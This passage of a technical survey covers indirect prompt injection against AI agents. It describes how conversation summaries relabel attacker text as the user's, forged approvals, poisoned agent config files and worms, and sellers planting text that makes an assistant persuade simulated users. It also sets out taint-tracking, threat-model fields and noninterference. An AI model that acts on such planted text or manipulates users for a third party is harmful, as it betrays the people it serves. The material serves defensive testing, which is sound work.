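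The researchers then gave agents saved claims with no record of the source. The agents could not tell when they should act on a claim, and did so in 50.3% of cases in which they should not have and 49.4% of cases in which they should have. Naming the source in the note's wording reduced the rate of wrongful actions only to 40.5%, while adding a correct label in a separate field reduced it to 5.8%. Agents could act wrongly without an injected instruction, even when the claim was true.

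The same loss can happen within one session, when a harness summarises a conversation that has grown too long. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In every case, the harness put the summary into the new context as a user message. Text from a tool output, which has the lowest authority, can therefore reappear in the message role reserved for the user.

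A conversation summary can carry information from an attacker into a program that reads the user's request and decides which actions to permit. In one test, a user gives the agent the landlord's bank account and asks what a notice says. The notice, which the attacker wrote, lists a different account and contains no instruction. The harness then summarises the conversation, and the user asks the agent to pay the rent. When the program worked from the summary, it permitted payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with GPT-4o writing the permissions and 59% with GPT-5.5. When it worked from the user's own words, it never permitted that payment. In a follow-up with GPT-5.4 mini as the agent, the money went to the attacker in 33 of 80 sessions.

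The models that wrote the summaries were good at spotting commands. They marked planted instructions as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, but they rarely marked an account number that looked like ordinary data. Fei and colleagues prove that careful reading cannot fix this. Let p_L be the chance that a check permits an action based on a genuine record, and p_A the chance that it permits one based on a forged record. For any check that sees only the text,

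p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between genuine and forged texts. It is 1 if the two never overlap and 0 if the imitation is perfect. When it is 0, the check must permit forged texts exactly as often as genuine ones, so only a record of authorship kept outside the text can distinguish them.

Some harnesses lose that record before the model begins to summarise. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, examined nine coding harnesses. Five of them convert the conversation into one block of plain text with labels showing who said what, and a web page or file can imitate those labels. In 15 trials per harness, the summary recorded a planted approval as the user's own in 87% to 100% of cases. The other four keep each message's role in a separate field that outsiders can't write to, and their summaries never made this error.

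Codex is one of those four. This does not conflict with what Fei and colleagues found, because the two studies looked at different steps. Codex keeps the roles separate while the model writes the summary, then gives the finished summary the user's role. Since October 2026, the component of Codex that reviews risky actions has treated these summaries as the assistant's words.

Dabirsiaghi also lists who could carry out the attack. A colleague could edit a project document, a software package's author could edit its documentation, and anyone could set up a troubleshooting page and wait for the agent to find it. In a live test with one harness, pi, the agent ran the attacker's command in about half the sessions, and never when the page was clean. Setting up a troubleshooting page takes about as much effort as sending an email, although the attacker can't choose who finds it.

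### Messages from other agents

The assistant's research agent could return a malicious answer because the attacker runs the agent. An agent the attacker doesn't run could also return one if it reads a malicious web page and passes on the contents.

An attacker who runs a connected agent controls every word of its replies, sees the questions and can adjust the next answer. To do this, the attacker must persuade the company to connect the agent or take over one already in use, which is about as hard as placing a malicious tool and harder than sending an email. An attacker who relies on an honest agent needs only a page that the agent will read, but the planted text has to survive the agent's rewriting, and the attacker may never learn whether it did. A signature on each message would expose an impostor but not planted text, because an honest agent would sign an answer it had copied from a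 hostile page.

Fei and colleagues note that when Claude Code delegates work, the main agent writes the request and the harness delivers it to the helper as a user message. If the main agent copies text from a supplier's email into that request, the helper receives that text under the user's role.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested attacks on a system of six agents that analyses financial documents. An orchestrator assigns work to five specialists, which retrieve documents, run code, analyse results, check compliance and write the output. The attacker can't control any of the agents, but does control content that at least one of them processes. Paul and Nandy define 14 types of attack in four categories. An attack succeeded if an agent did something outside its permitted role.

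| Category | Types of attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection through user input | 3 | 19% |
| Indirect injection through tool outputs | 4 | 43% |
| Injection through messages between agents | 4 | 31% |
| Manipulation of the orchestrator, which spreads to the whole system | 3 | 28% |

The four attacks on messages had success rates of 26% to 36%. The most successful attack put instructions in one agent's answer to another. The other three imitated the format of system messages, flooded the receiving agent with text, or got an agent to delegate work to another agent it should not have used.

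The 31% is a rough figure from a single system. Paul and Nandy tried 50 payloads for each type of attack and revised the ones that failed early on. They ran them on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all now old models, and reported the highest of the three rates, which pushes the figure up. With 200 payloads in the category, chance alone gives a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

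It is also unclear how much of the route the 31% covers. The attacker is supposed to control only outside content, yet the descriptions of these attacks begin with an agent that is already compromised. If the figure measures only the step from one agent to the next, the attacker must first compromise an agent. If that works 43% of the time, as with tool outputs, the whole chain would succeed about 13% of the time (0.43 × 0.31), assuming the two steps are independent. A test of the honest-relay case should start with the web page and count an attack as successful only if it reaches the last agent.

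### When the company that supplies the data is the attacker

In all of these cases, the attacker puts text somewhere it does not belong. A seller, however, is entitled to describe its own product, and an agent that compares products has to read the description. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) studies what happens when the seller also uses that description to direct the agent.

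The seller in their study can write only about its own product. It knows nothing about the user and can't change the factual record, the competing offers or the agent's permissions. Its planted directions, which are the same for every user, tell the agent to keep the product in focus, connect it to whatever the agent knows about the user, and offer help with the next step. The agent can see the user's preferences and history, so it personalizes the persuasion itself, and the seller never receives any private information.

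GPT-5 acted as the assistant, and six other model setups played the user. Each simulated user chose among three products, or none, in 144 test cases per condition. The promoted product always met the user's basic requirements, but in a third of cases it was worse than its rivals on quality and cost. Compared with neutral product text, the planted directions increased the share of cases in which the user chose the promoted product by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three agent environments. Every simulated user chose it more often in every environment. Real people may be harder to persuade than models, so these figures show that the agent's advice changed enough to affect simulated users' choices, but do not predict sales.

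Many common checks would miss this attack because the seller is who it claims to be, its facts can be accurate, and the agent stays within its permissions. A scoring rule that looks for forbidden tool calls would record no attack, because the user makes the final decision.

A stranger would need to offer a product that the agent has reason to consider, which takes more effort than sending an email. An existing supplier needs no new access. When the employee asks the office assistant what the supplier wants changed in the contract, the assistant has to read the supplier's own description of the changes, and the supplier can include text aimed at the assistant as well as the employee.

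## How do you list the control points of a particular agent?

A tester who lists the office assistant's inputs from memory will probably include the inbox but forget the notes. The following procedure makes such omissions less likely.

1. List everything that can enter the agent's context.
2. For each item, name every party who can write to it.
3. Mark an item if any of those parties lacks the user's authority to give the agent instructions.
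4. Mark every store or channel that an agent can write to after reading a marked item. Repeat until a round adds nothing new.
5. Pair each marked item with the harmful actions it could lead to.

### Inputs, writers and authority

The best place to start step 1 is the harness code that assembles the context, because all the text the model receives passes through it. Lynch and Harang, who test AI systems at NVIDIA by attacking them, provide a useful checklist in *From Prompts to Pwns* (2025). Their diagram, which they label "incomplete", lists nine inputs: the user's messages, retrieved documents, web data, tool descriptions, tool outputs, conversation history, memory from earlier sessions, messages from other agents, and the model's own working notes.

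The list should go down to individual fields. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) describes four reported vulnerabilities in which text reached the model from easily overlooked places: the details of a Slack channel, the headers of error logs, the name of a linked resource, and parts of a file path. OpenClaw put the channel details at the start of the system prompt, so anyone who could edit them could write into the prompt. For the office assistant, "email" should therefore be split into the sender's name, subject line, body, attachment names, and attachment contents.

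Step 2 is to list everyone who could write to an item, which is often more people than normally do. For example, a customer can get text into the company's logs.

Step 3 separates supplying information from giving orders. The supplier may tell the assistant what it wants changed in the contract but has no authority to tell it where to send files, so the inbox gets a mark. The mark means only that some of the text there may come from people whose orders the assistant should not take. One such person is enough, so the shared index gets a mark even if colleagues wrote nearly all of it. Authority can also vary by task, and the tester should record exceptions such as a to-do list that the employee tells the assistant to complete.

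### How marks spread

Lynch and Harang list three inputs that a model's output can also affect: conversation history, memory and messages between agents. An agent can read an attacker's text in the inbox, save it in a note, and read it again as memory in a later session. In step 4, you look for these routes.

Let M₀ be the set of items marked at step 3. For each agent a, let R(a) be everything it can read and W(a) everything it can write. Each round then computes

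Mₖ₊₁ = Mₖ ∪ ⋃ { W(a) : R(a) ∩ Mₖ ≠ ∅ }.

If an agent can read anything in the marked set, everything it can write is added to the set. The set only grows and the list of items is finite, so the process has to end.

The office assistant reads email, so in the first round you mark its notes, its conversation summaries, the files it can edit and the requests it sends to the research agent. The research agent reads web pages, so you mark its answers in the same round. If the company instead limited the research agent to a database that only trusted staff can edit, you would leave its answers unmarked in the first round. But the research agent also reads the assistant's requests, which are already marked because they may repeat text from an email, so you would mark its answers in the second round.

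The formula ignores the order in which agents read and write. This keeps the work manageable, because a tester only has to check what each agent can read and write, not every path the data could take. Lynch and Harang point out that in a fixed sequence of model calls, a designer knows the whole flow of data in advance, and if the sequence branches, the designer can still trace every path. Once an agent can loop, as the office assistant does, the number of possible paths grows exponentially, and nobody can check them all.

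The table applies all five steps to the assistant. The last column gives one harmful action per input as a starting point for testing.

| Input | Who can write to it directly | Marked at | A harmful action to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message and built-in tool descriptions | The company and the harness's developer | Never | None |
| The employee's typed request | The employee | Never | None |
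| Text the employee pastes into a request | Whoever wrote the text | Step 3 | Sending a reply the employee did not ask for |
| Tool descriptions from outside servers | Each server's publisher | Step 3 | Changing the recipient of an email |
| Emails and attachments | Anyone with the address | Step 3 | Forwarding private mail to an outsider |
| Documents in the shared index | Staff, and outsiders whose documents the company indexes | Step 3 | Agreeing to false contract terms in a reply |
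| Web pages | Site owners, people who post there, advertisers | Step 3 | Opening a web address that contains private data |
| Issues, proposed changes and packages in the code repository | Anyone with an account, package authors | Step 3 | Running a planted command |
| Command output and logs | Authors of the programs, and users whose input the programs repeat | Step 3 | Deleting files as a supposed repair |
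| The repository's configuration file for the assistant | The company's developers | Step 4, because the assistant can edit the file after reading an email | Running a planted command in every later session |
| The assistant's notes | The assistant | Step 4, because it reads email and then saves notes | Sending later invoices to the wrong address |
| Summaries of long conversations | The model that writes them | Step 4, because the conversation includes tool outputs | Putting an attacker's bank details in a reply |
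| The research agent's answers | The research agent | Step 4, because it reads web pages | Repeating a false claim to the supplier |
| Requests to the research agent (an input to that agent) | The assistant | Step 4, because the assistant reads email | Searching the web with private data in the search terms |

The configuration file is probably the easiest of these to miss. Only the company's developers are supposed to write it, but it sits in a folder the assistant can edit, and the harness loads it with the standing instructions. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, searched the source code of three agent frameworks and found 31 such stores that an agent could write to with its normal permissions and whose contents the harness could later load into the context. The harness loaded 26 into the user prompt and the other five into the system prompt.

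Applied strictly, step 4 would also mark the employee's typed requests, because the employee reads the assistant's replies before deciding what to type next. The procedure leaves those requests unmarked because it is meant to protect the employee's authority. A misleading reply still belongs in step 5 as a possible harm.

In step 5, the tester lists the harmful actions the assistant could take, which are sending an email, running a command, editing a file, opening a web address and misleading the employee. All of the assistant's tools are available in the same context, so any marked input could in principle lead to any of these five actions. Eleven marked inputs enter the assistant's own context, which gives 55 pairs of input and action. The tester can remove a pair if the harness makes the action impossible, for instance by withdrawing the email tool whenever the assistant has read a web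 page. Requiring the employee to approve every email lowers the risk, but the pair stays on the list because people sometimes approve things they have not read carefully.

It also helps to record why each item was marked. If the notes were marked because the assistant reads email, a realistic test is to send an email and check what the assistant does in a later session. Writing directly into the notes skips the steps at which the attack might fail.

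### Too many marks

After step 4, only the system message, the built-in tool descriptions and the employee's typed words are unmarked. Some of the other marks are surely unnecessary. For example, if the assistant reads a newsletter and then saves a note about the employee's preferred font, the newsletter probably did not affect the note.

Security researchers call such a mark "taint" when it labels data that came from, or was influenced by, an untrusted source. Lynch and Harang's rule is "Once tainted, always untrusted". Zha and Wang likewise treat everything an agent writes after an untrusted read as tainted until a check outside the model clears it. They accept marking some text unnecessarily because they argue that no general method can decide whether a text the agent has read affected a particular later decision. Asking the model would not settle this either, because according to Dash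 and colleagues, language models can't reliably tell which source a passage came from when the context combines several.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the result "label explosion", where every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels stop being useful. One remedy it discusses is a controlled exception, in which somebody decides that a piece of untrusted data may count as trusted for a particular purpose. For example, the employee might read a saved note and confirm it. Zha and Wang allow a narrower exception for a trusted program that reads a tainted file and passes on only a limited result, such as an error code or whether the file is valid. If the research agent could return only "yes" or "no", an attacker could still make the answer wrong but could not use it to give the assistant instructions.

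Software can also estimate which inputs affected an action. *Sightline* (2026) tests a method that keeps only the labels of those inputs. With Qwen3-8B as the agent's model, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels, with a miss rate of 3.9% of episodes. That might be a good trade for a system that would otherwise block half of the employee's requests. It is less attractive for drawing up a complete list, because a missing label may leave an attack untested, while an extra one only takes the tester some time. A tester can keep all the labels and use the estimates to decide what to test first.

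### Catalogues of sources and sinks

Catalogues of common tools can speed up steps 1 and 5. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines a source as any tool whose return value may contain content an attacker controls, and a sink as any tool whose use may have an effect that matters for security. The paper lists web search, document retrieval, memory, browsers and internal files as sources. Its sinks include tools that run code, send email, write files, upload data, create calendar events and post to Slack.

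The definition of a source covers only what tools return, so a tester who relied on the catalogue alone would miss tool descriptions and conversation summaries. The same tool can also belong in both lists. For example, a tool that saves notes is usually harmless by itself, but everything it saves may become a source in the next session.

A source can affect a sink in three ways, according to Cai and colleagues:

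- **Copied content.** Material from the source appears in the sink call, possibly reworded. For example, the assistant copies a false bank account number from an email into its reply.
- **Influence on a decision.** The source changes whether the agent uses a sink, or which one, but none of its text appears in the call. An email describes a new company policy on forwarding mail, and the assistant forwards an unrelated message.
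- **Reuse across sessions.** The agent saves the source's content, and it affects a sink call in a later session.

The second kind is the hardest to detect, because the text of the call contains no trace of the source. Cai and colleagues define it by replacing what the source returned with neutral content. If the call disappears or its arguments change, the source influenced it.

The NeuroTaint tool looks for all three kinds in the log of a finished run. It first checks whether text from a source appears in the arguments of a sink call. To do this, it adds a unique string to what each source returns and searches for that string later. It also measures how much wording the source and the arguments share and how similar they are in meaning, using both the whole source and smaller pieces of it. If these checks find nothing, it shows another language model the agent's history with the source's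 content replaced and asks whether the agent would still have made the call. When the agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint saves the labels too, so it can trace the content to its source in a later session.

The team tested it on TaintBench, which they built from 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. The source was meant to affect the sink in only half of the scenarios, though many of the others also contained both a source and a sink. They compared it with a detector modelled on FIDES, a defence that restricts tool calls according to labels on the data.

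| Detector | Real flows found (of 200) | False alarms (of 200) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 | 0.928 |
| FIDES-style baseline | 108 | 106 | 0.522 |

The F1 score combines precision (P), the share of alarms that are correct, with recall (R), the share of real flows that the detector finds. It is 2PR / (P + R). The gap was largest for flows across sessions or agents, where NeuroTaint found 28 of 30 and the baseline found 5.

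The gap may not be so large elsewhere, for several reasons. The same team designed the tool and the benchmark around the same three kinds of flow. The baseline raised no alarm in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of the 92 flows it missed. A detector that raised an alarm in all 400 scenarios would have an F1 of 0.667, so the baseline's 0.522 is very easy to beat. On two older benchmarks of unsafe tool use, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, the two detectors did about equally well.

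NeuroTaint also raised false alarms in all 14 scenarios where the source and the sink call shared only a topic. This would be a nuisance for the office assistant, because when the employee asks for a reply about a contract, the emails, the indexed documents and the reply will all be about that contract.

The score also depends on the agent's model. Recall was 0.935 in the main test, which used GPT-4.1 mini, but fell to 0.547 with Claude Opus 4.6, at least partly because the stronger model often refused before it reached a sink. TaintBench labels each scenario by what it was designed to do, so a refusal by the agent can count as a miss by the detector.

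A catalogue can help you choose which pairs to consider at step 5. NeuroTaint analyses logs to find pairs that were connected in a particular run, so those pairs are worth testing early. It can't rule out a pair that wasn't connected in that run.

### Static analysis

Static analysis, which examines code without running it, suits step 1 because it can find inputs that an agent has never read. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads an agent's source code and draws a graph of its prompts, models, tools, memory and approval rules, and of other agents it can call. In the paper's example, one agent searches the web and can hand its work to another, which can send email. The two also share a memory store. The graph shows both routes from the web to the email tool, through the handoff and through the shared memory, and so completes much of steps 4 and 5.

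AgentFlow can't predict what a model will decide, so it includes every flow the program permits and, like step 4, will often include too much. Among 5,399 agent programs, it flagged 238 in which text from a prompt might reach a tool that can do harm. It works on programs built with any of five common frameworks but doesn't cover finished products such as Claude Code. A company might therefore be able to use it on an assistant it built, but probably not on one it bought. In either case, the tester still has to find out who can write to each input.

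A graph of the agent's own code also shows little of what happens inside the MCP servers that supply many of its tools. To analyse a server, software must first find its entry points, the places in the code where outside requests arrive. Ordinary web frameworks usually declare these in a standard way, but *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) found much more variety in 200 MCP projects. Developers declared each tool directly in 54 of 100 Python projects and 30 of 100 JavaScript or TypeScript projects. In 57 of the 200, a general handler received requests and passed each one to the right piece of code. Another 44 used a custom or mixed arrangement, or one that a quick check did not identify. Software that detects only direct declarations would therefore fully cover fewer than half of these projects.

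The analysis tool MCP-BiFlow first matches each tool name that a server advertises to the code that runs when an agent calls it. It then traces data to check whether the arguments of a call can reach a dangerous operation, such as running a system command, and whether content from elsewhere, such as a web page or a log, can reach the called tool's output. The second check matters most for listing control points, because it identifies tools whose outputs contain text that outsiders can write, which a tool's name may not reveal. In one known vulnerability, a server for managing software containers returned log content that could influence the agent's next tool call.

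MCP-BiFlow found 30 of 32 known vulnerabilities, while the best of four other tools found 11. Hou and colleagues then ran it on 15,452 servers, where it produced 549 groups of suspicious findings. Manual review confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers and rejected 431. In many of the rejected cases, the outsider's input did not control the flagged operation, or the server's checks made it safe. In a separate comparison, disabling the part that finds entry points reduced the number of confirmed findings from 424 to 287.

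These figures are better evidence of bugs in servers than of how many tools return outsiders' text. Of the 118 confirmed paths, 111 ended in the server running code. A tool that fetches web pages and returns them unchanged may have no bug, but it still belongs on the tester's list.

Finding a dangerous operation is also only a small part of step 5. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) found 23,866 potentially sensitive operations in 67 collections of agent code, and its software traced 41% of them back to an input. An attacker may be able to influence a command in one tool but not the same command in another tool that always replaces the input with a fixed value. Some of the remaining 59% may still be unsafe, because the analysis follows data mainly within nearby code and can miss longer routes. Of 22 cases that Cui reproduced in detail, one was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting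 a decision, and existing safeguards protected the other 20.

Static alerts can be hard to use even when they are correct. Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *VIPER-MCP* that an alert often identifies a file but not the tool it belongs to, so they ran the suspected tools to confirm each finding. They confirmed 106 vulnerabilities in a scan of 39,884 code repositories.

The main weakness of static analysis is that it can't trace data through the model. It can show that an email goes into the model and that a tool call comes out, but not whether the email affected the call. AgentFlow assumes that it might have, while MCP-BiFlow's analysis stops at the edge of the server. MCP-BiFlow also doesn't directly cover malicious tool descriptions, and it may miss tools that a server creates while running.

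### Logs of ordinary runs

A tester can also give the assistant ordinary tasks, with no attack present, and record everything the harness adds to the context. This may reveal inputs missing from the list, such as a file the assistant always opens first or a header nobody knew the harness included. It also shows which inputs the assistant reads often. To check a particular place, the tester can put a harmless unique string there and see whether it appears in the context.

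Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, used logs in this way to build a test for agents that work through a command line. They needed to put information where an agent would come across it without being told to look. For each of 89 tasks, they studied how three leading agents had solved it, had a language model score the possible places, and had a person choose. If the agents had no file in common, they put the text in the output of a frequently used command.

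They then ran ten models on the tasks, three times each. The text appeared in the context in 78% to 90% of trials, depending on the model. Logs are therefore a good guide to what agents will read, but agents still missed the text in at least a tenth of trials, even though it was placed where earlier agents had read. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the three models whose earlier runs the team had studied, encountered it in 82% of trials. A log from one model is only a rough guide to what another will read, so a company should repeat the exercise when it changes models.

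Rare reads are a bigger problem. Suppose the assistant never opens a certain folder in 100 logged runs. If p is the chance that it opens the folder in any one run, the chance of seeing no such read is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is still 5% when p is about 0.03. So if the logged tasks are typical, the assistant could still open the folder in 3% of runs, which is six times a week in a company that runs it 200 times a week.

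Attackers can also make an agent read a rarely used input more often. They can write a document to match a question they expect, as Zou and colleagues did in PoisonedRAG, or plant a link that leads the agent to a page it would never have visited. A log of clean runs contains no such documents or links. The log can be a reason to add an input to the list or test it earlier, but an input that never appears in the log should stay on the list.

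## How can attacker control be stated precisely?

The list of marked inputs shows where an outsider can write to the office assistant. To test one of those inputs, you also have to decide how much the outsider can write there, what they know about the assistant and what they want it to do. Researchers who study indirect prompt injection make very different assumptions about all three.

### Four attackers under one name

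*IterInject* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) lets the attacker replace the entire contents of one outside source, such as an email or a web page. This is written as oₜ = p, where oₜ is what the agent reads at step t and p is the payload. In *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang et al., 2026), the attacker adds a payload δ to otherwise harmless retrieved text Cₜ, written as Cₜ ⊕ δ. He and colleagues allow payloads in any subset of the tool outputs, at any step and across several steps. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) lets the attacker control only the content of tool outputs, not tool descriptions, but assumes that the attacker knows the model's weights and the exact defence.

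| Threat model | What the attacker can write | What the attacker knows | What the attacker sees | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | All of one outside source | Not the system prompt, the user's request or the weights | The agent's visible actions and what it reads | A chosen action at any step |
| Ying and colleagues | An addition to retrieved text | Unspecified | Unspecified | An unauthorised tool call |
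| He and colleagues, "realistic" attacker | Any number of tool outputs | Nothing about the agent, the defence or the task | Nothing | An extra tool call, or changed arguments in a call the task needs |
| He and colleagues, "adaptive" attacker | Any number of tool outputs | The agent, the defence and the task | Everything that goes into and comes out of the agent | The same |
| Russinovich | The content of tool outputs | The weights and the exact defence | The agent's output and, in the strongest test, the model's internal calculations | A call to a tool the attacker chose, or attacker-chosen content in a legitimate call |

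You can't rank these attackers from weakest to strongest, because the "realistic" attacker can write to more places than the one in IterInject but can't see how the agent responds.

A paper's definition of its attack can also differ from the attack it tests. Chen and colleagues define their attack as a full replacement. But in AgentDojo, one of their two benchmarks and a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks, they put the payload into slots that the benchmark provides.

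### Nine things to write down

These differences suggest that a specification of attacker control could have nine fields: which inputs the attacker can write to, how many it can write to at once, the write mode, the length and format, the timing, the persistence, and the attacker's knowledge, feedback and goal.

The number of inputs matters because an attacker can use one to support another. For example, an attacker who can write to both the inbox and the shared index could plant a false forwarding policy in the index and then send an email that cites it. Eleven marked inputs enter the office assistant's own context, so an attacker who can write to any subset of them has 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 combinations to choose from. Nobody will test them all, so it is more useful to name one input, or a pair that one person could realistically reach.

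The write mode is how the attacker's text gets in. An attacker may add text to an existing item, fill in one field, create a new item or replace a whole item. Replacing an item removes genuine text that might compete with the payload, but it also removes whatever the user wanted from that text. An attacker who can't read the original can't put it back, so the agent may fail at its task and the user may notice.

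An input's length and format limits determine which payloads fit in it. The payloads that Korgul and colleagues planted on websites would fit easily in an email but not in the name of an attachment.

Timing covers whether the attacker writes the text before or after seeing the agent's query. Most attackers have to write it before. Someone who runs a search engine or an MCP server is in a much stronger position, because they see the query first and can tailor the answer to it. Persistence covers how long the text stays and whether the attacker can change it. The owner of a website can edit a page after an agent's first visit, but the sender of an email usually can't edit it after sending.

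A precise statement of attacker control includes what the attacker knows about the user's task, the tools, the model and any defence. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers may know an open-source agent's system prompt and work out the current task from observable actions. They usually can't see other users' private data or the exact security rules.

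Chen and colleagues measured how much feedback helps an attacker. After each attempt, their software classified the agent's response as a success, a partial success, a refusal or no reaction, and a second model used this classification to rewrite the payload. They tested 120 harmful actions from the InjecAgent benchmark, with Qwen3.5-27B as the agent's model. Without feedback, a plain instruction never worked. With feedback, and an average of about four rewrites per target, the success rate rose to 18%. Payloads that started from a known disguise succeeded 24% of the time without feedback and 67% of the time with it.

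An attacker who emails the office assistant gets far less feedback than that, unless they can practice on their own copy of the product. Russinovich includes such a test, in which the attacker builds a copy of the defended system by applying the published method to a public model. A specification should therefore record where the feedback comes from and how many attempts the attacker gets.

The last field is the goal, which He and colleagues divide into two kinds. Some goals require a tool the user's task doesn't need, as when the employee asks for a summary and the assistant sends an email. Others only change the arguments of a call the task needs anyway, as when the employee asks for an email and the assistant sends it to the wrong person. Withdrawing unneeded tools helps only with the first kind. Russinovich draws a similar line, and his defence largely stopped attacks that took over the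 choice of tool but only reduced those that changed an argument. Russinovich also records cases in which planted text leaks into another legitimate call, but doesn't count them as successful attacks. Another team might, so the goal needs a rule for what counts as success.

### Short notations for a single attack

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, write an attack as

I = (s, ρ, g),

where s is the input (they call it a surface), ρ is the technique and g is the attacker's goal. An example is (email, forged approval, send out a summary of the inbox). LivePI has seven inputs, twelve techniques and five goals, which would make 420 combinations, but only 169 are in the benchmark because many techniques don't suit a given input. In a group chat, for instance, the attacker simply asks.

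For a run τ, they define

Success(τ) = A(τ) · M(τ).

A is 1 if the planted content affected the run, and M is 1 if the attacker's goal came about. The factor A keeps the score from counting runs where the goal came about by accident. For example, Llama 3.3 issued dangerous commands even on LogJack's harmless records, and a tester who looked only at M could mistake that sort of error for a successful attack.

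Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, use a different pair:

I = (c, ℓ), with ℓ = (s, p).

Here c is the planted content and ℓ is its location, which consists of an input s and a position p at the start, middle or end of that input. In LivePI, the technique covers both the wording of a payload and its placement. Guo and colleagues separate the two so they can change the location while keeping the wording fixed. Changing the location affects the success rate.

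Both notations identify individual attacks, but neither includes the attacker's knowledge, the number of attempts or the length limit. The threat model therefore still needs its own description.

### The inbox, written out

Here is a full specification for one attacker against the office assistant's inbox. The limits are illustrative, and a company would take its own from its mail system.

| Field | Specification |
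|---|---|
| Inputs | The employee's inbox: sender's name, subject line, body, attachment names and attachment contents |
| Number | One email per attempt, and no other input |
| Write mode | Creates a new message, and cannot change or delete anyone else's |
| Length and format | Up to 10,000 characters of text, with links but no images |
| Timing | Sends the email before the employee types the request |
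| Persistence | The email stays until the employee deletes it, and the attacker cannot edit it |
| Knowledge | The employee's name and address, the supplier's name and the product's public documentation, but not the system message, the request or the other emails |
| Feedback | Emails that arrive at the attacker's own address, over at most 20 attempts |
| Goal | The assistant emails the attacker text from another message in the inbox |

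We deliberately leave open whether the assistant reads the email. The attacker can guess that the assistant will search for the supplier's name and put that name in the subject line, but the search may still rank genuine emails higher. The tester should therefore start the test by sending the email, and separately record how often the assistant reads it.

To test whether the attack met its goal, the tester puts a unique string in another email and looks for it in anything the assistant sends to the attacker's address. Repeating the run without the attacker's email gives some evidence about factor A, because the assistant should then send nothing to that address.

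None of the attackers in the first table matches this one exactly. Chen and colleagues' attacker would replace the whole search result, while this one adds a message to it. He and colleagues' "realistic" attacker knows about as little as this one, but could also write to the web pages and files the assistant opens. LivePI has the most similar route, since its emails arrive in a real Gmail inbox and reach the agent as tool output.

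Once the specification exists, a tester can change one field at a time. Suppose the attacker has taken over the supplier's mailbox. The write mode now includes replies in an existing conversation, the attacker can read the earlier messages, and the assistant is almost certain to open the email. These changes make the attacker much more dangerous even though the input is the same.

### What would it mean to be secure?

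A low success rate across many attacks that fit the specification describes only the payloads the tester tried. A stronger claim must hold for everything the attacker could write, which requires defining what the assistant must never do.

Siu and colleagues judge each action in its context. An instruction to delete a certain file may be a legitimate cleanup or an attack, depending on who gave it and what the user asked for. They require four things of an action:

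- It belongs to a task the user authorised.
- It helps with that task.
- The instruction behind it came from an authorised source.
- It moves information only where the permissions allow.

On this account, an indirect prompt injection succeeds when the agent follows an instruction from an unauthorised source and the action doesn't serve the user's task. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) proposes the same four requirements as a shared basis for benchmarks.

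The third requirement is hard to check because it depends on which text in the context caused the action, and nobody can reliably determine this for a language model. Siu and colleagues assume ideal functions, which they call oracles, that supply the answer, so their definition specifies what a defence would need to find out without providing a way to do so.

### Integrity labels

Labels track what could have caused an action, which avoids having to determine what did. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives each piece of data an integrity label, either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). When software combines two pieces of data, the result takes the less trusted label, so T combined with U gives U.

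A more detailed label lists everyone who may have written the data. If Ana and Ben can edit a contract and the supplier wrote an email about it, a summary of both has the label

{Ana, Ben} ∪ {supplier} = {Ana, Ben, supplier}.

This works like the marks that spread through the office assistant's inputs, except that the names stay attached. By contrast, confidentiality labels list who may read the data, and when data is combined, the label keeps only the readers allowed to see every part.

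Because nobody can trace influence precisely through a model, Costa and colleagues give the model's response the combined label of everything in its context. They let the agent take a consequential action, such as sending an email, only if the decision to act and all the arguments are trusted. Once a supplier's email is in the context, every later decision is untrusted, so the agent can't send anything, whatever the email contains.

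In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails tells the agent to forward private mail to an outsider. The rule stops the agent from forwarding the private mail, but in a simple agent it also stops the summary from going to the manager. FIDES, the defence that Costa and colleagues built on these labels, avoids this problem by keeping untrusted text out of the context of the model that plans the actions.

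The guarantee also depends on the starting labels. Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so an instruction hidden in one would enter the context labeled T, and the rule would not block it.

### Noninterference

Noninterference is the strict property behind these labels. Take two runs of an agent that are identical except for the untrusted text. Integrity noninterference requires every trusted result to be the same in both runs. A model's output is partly random, so the requirement applies to probabilities. If inputs x and x′ differ only in their untrusted parts, then for every trusted result y,

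P(y | x) = P(y | x′).

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) proved a version of this for every program in a small programming language for agents, and checked the proof by computer. Their version has one exception: untrusted text may affect whether a program finishes. They also proved a limit on how much can leak this way. If a program fails to finish with probability d₁ in one case and d₂ in the other, the statistical distance between the results is at most (d₁ + d₂)/2. With failure rates of 10% and 20%, the distance is at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

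The confidentiality version changes the user's secrets instead. Whatever the attacker sends, nothing the attacker receives may depend on those secrets.

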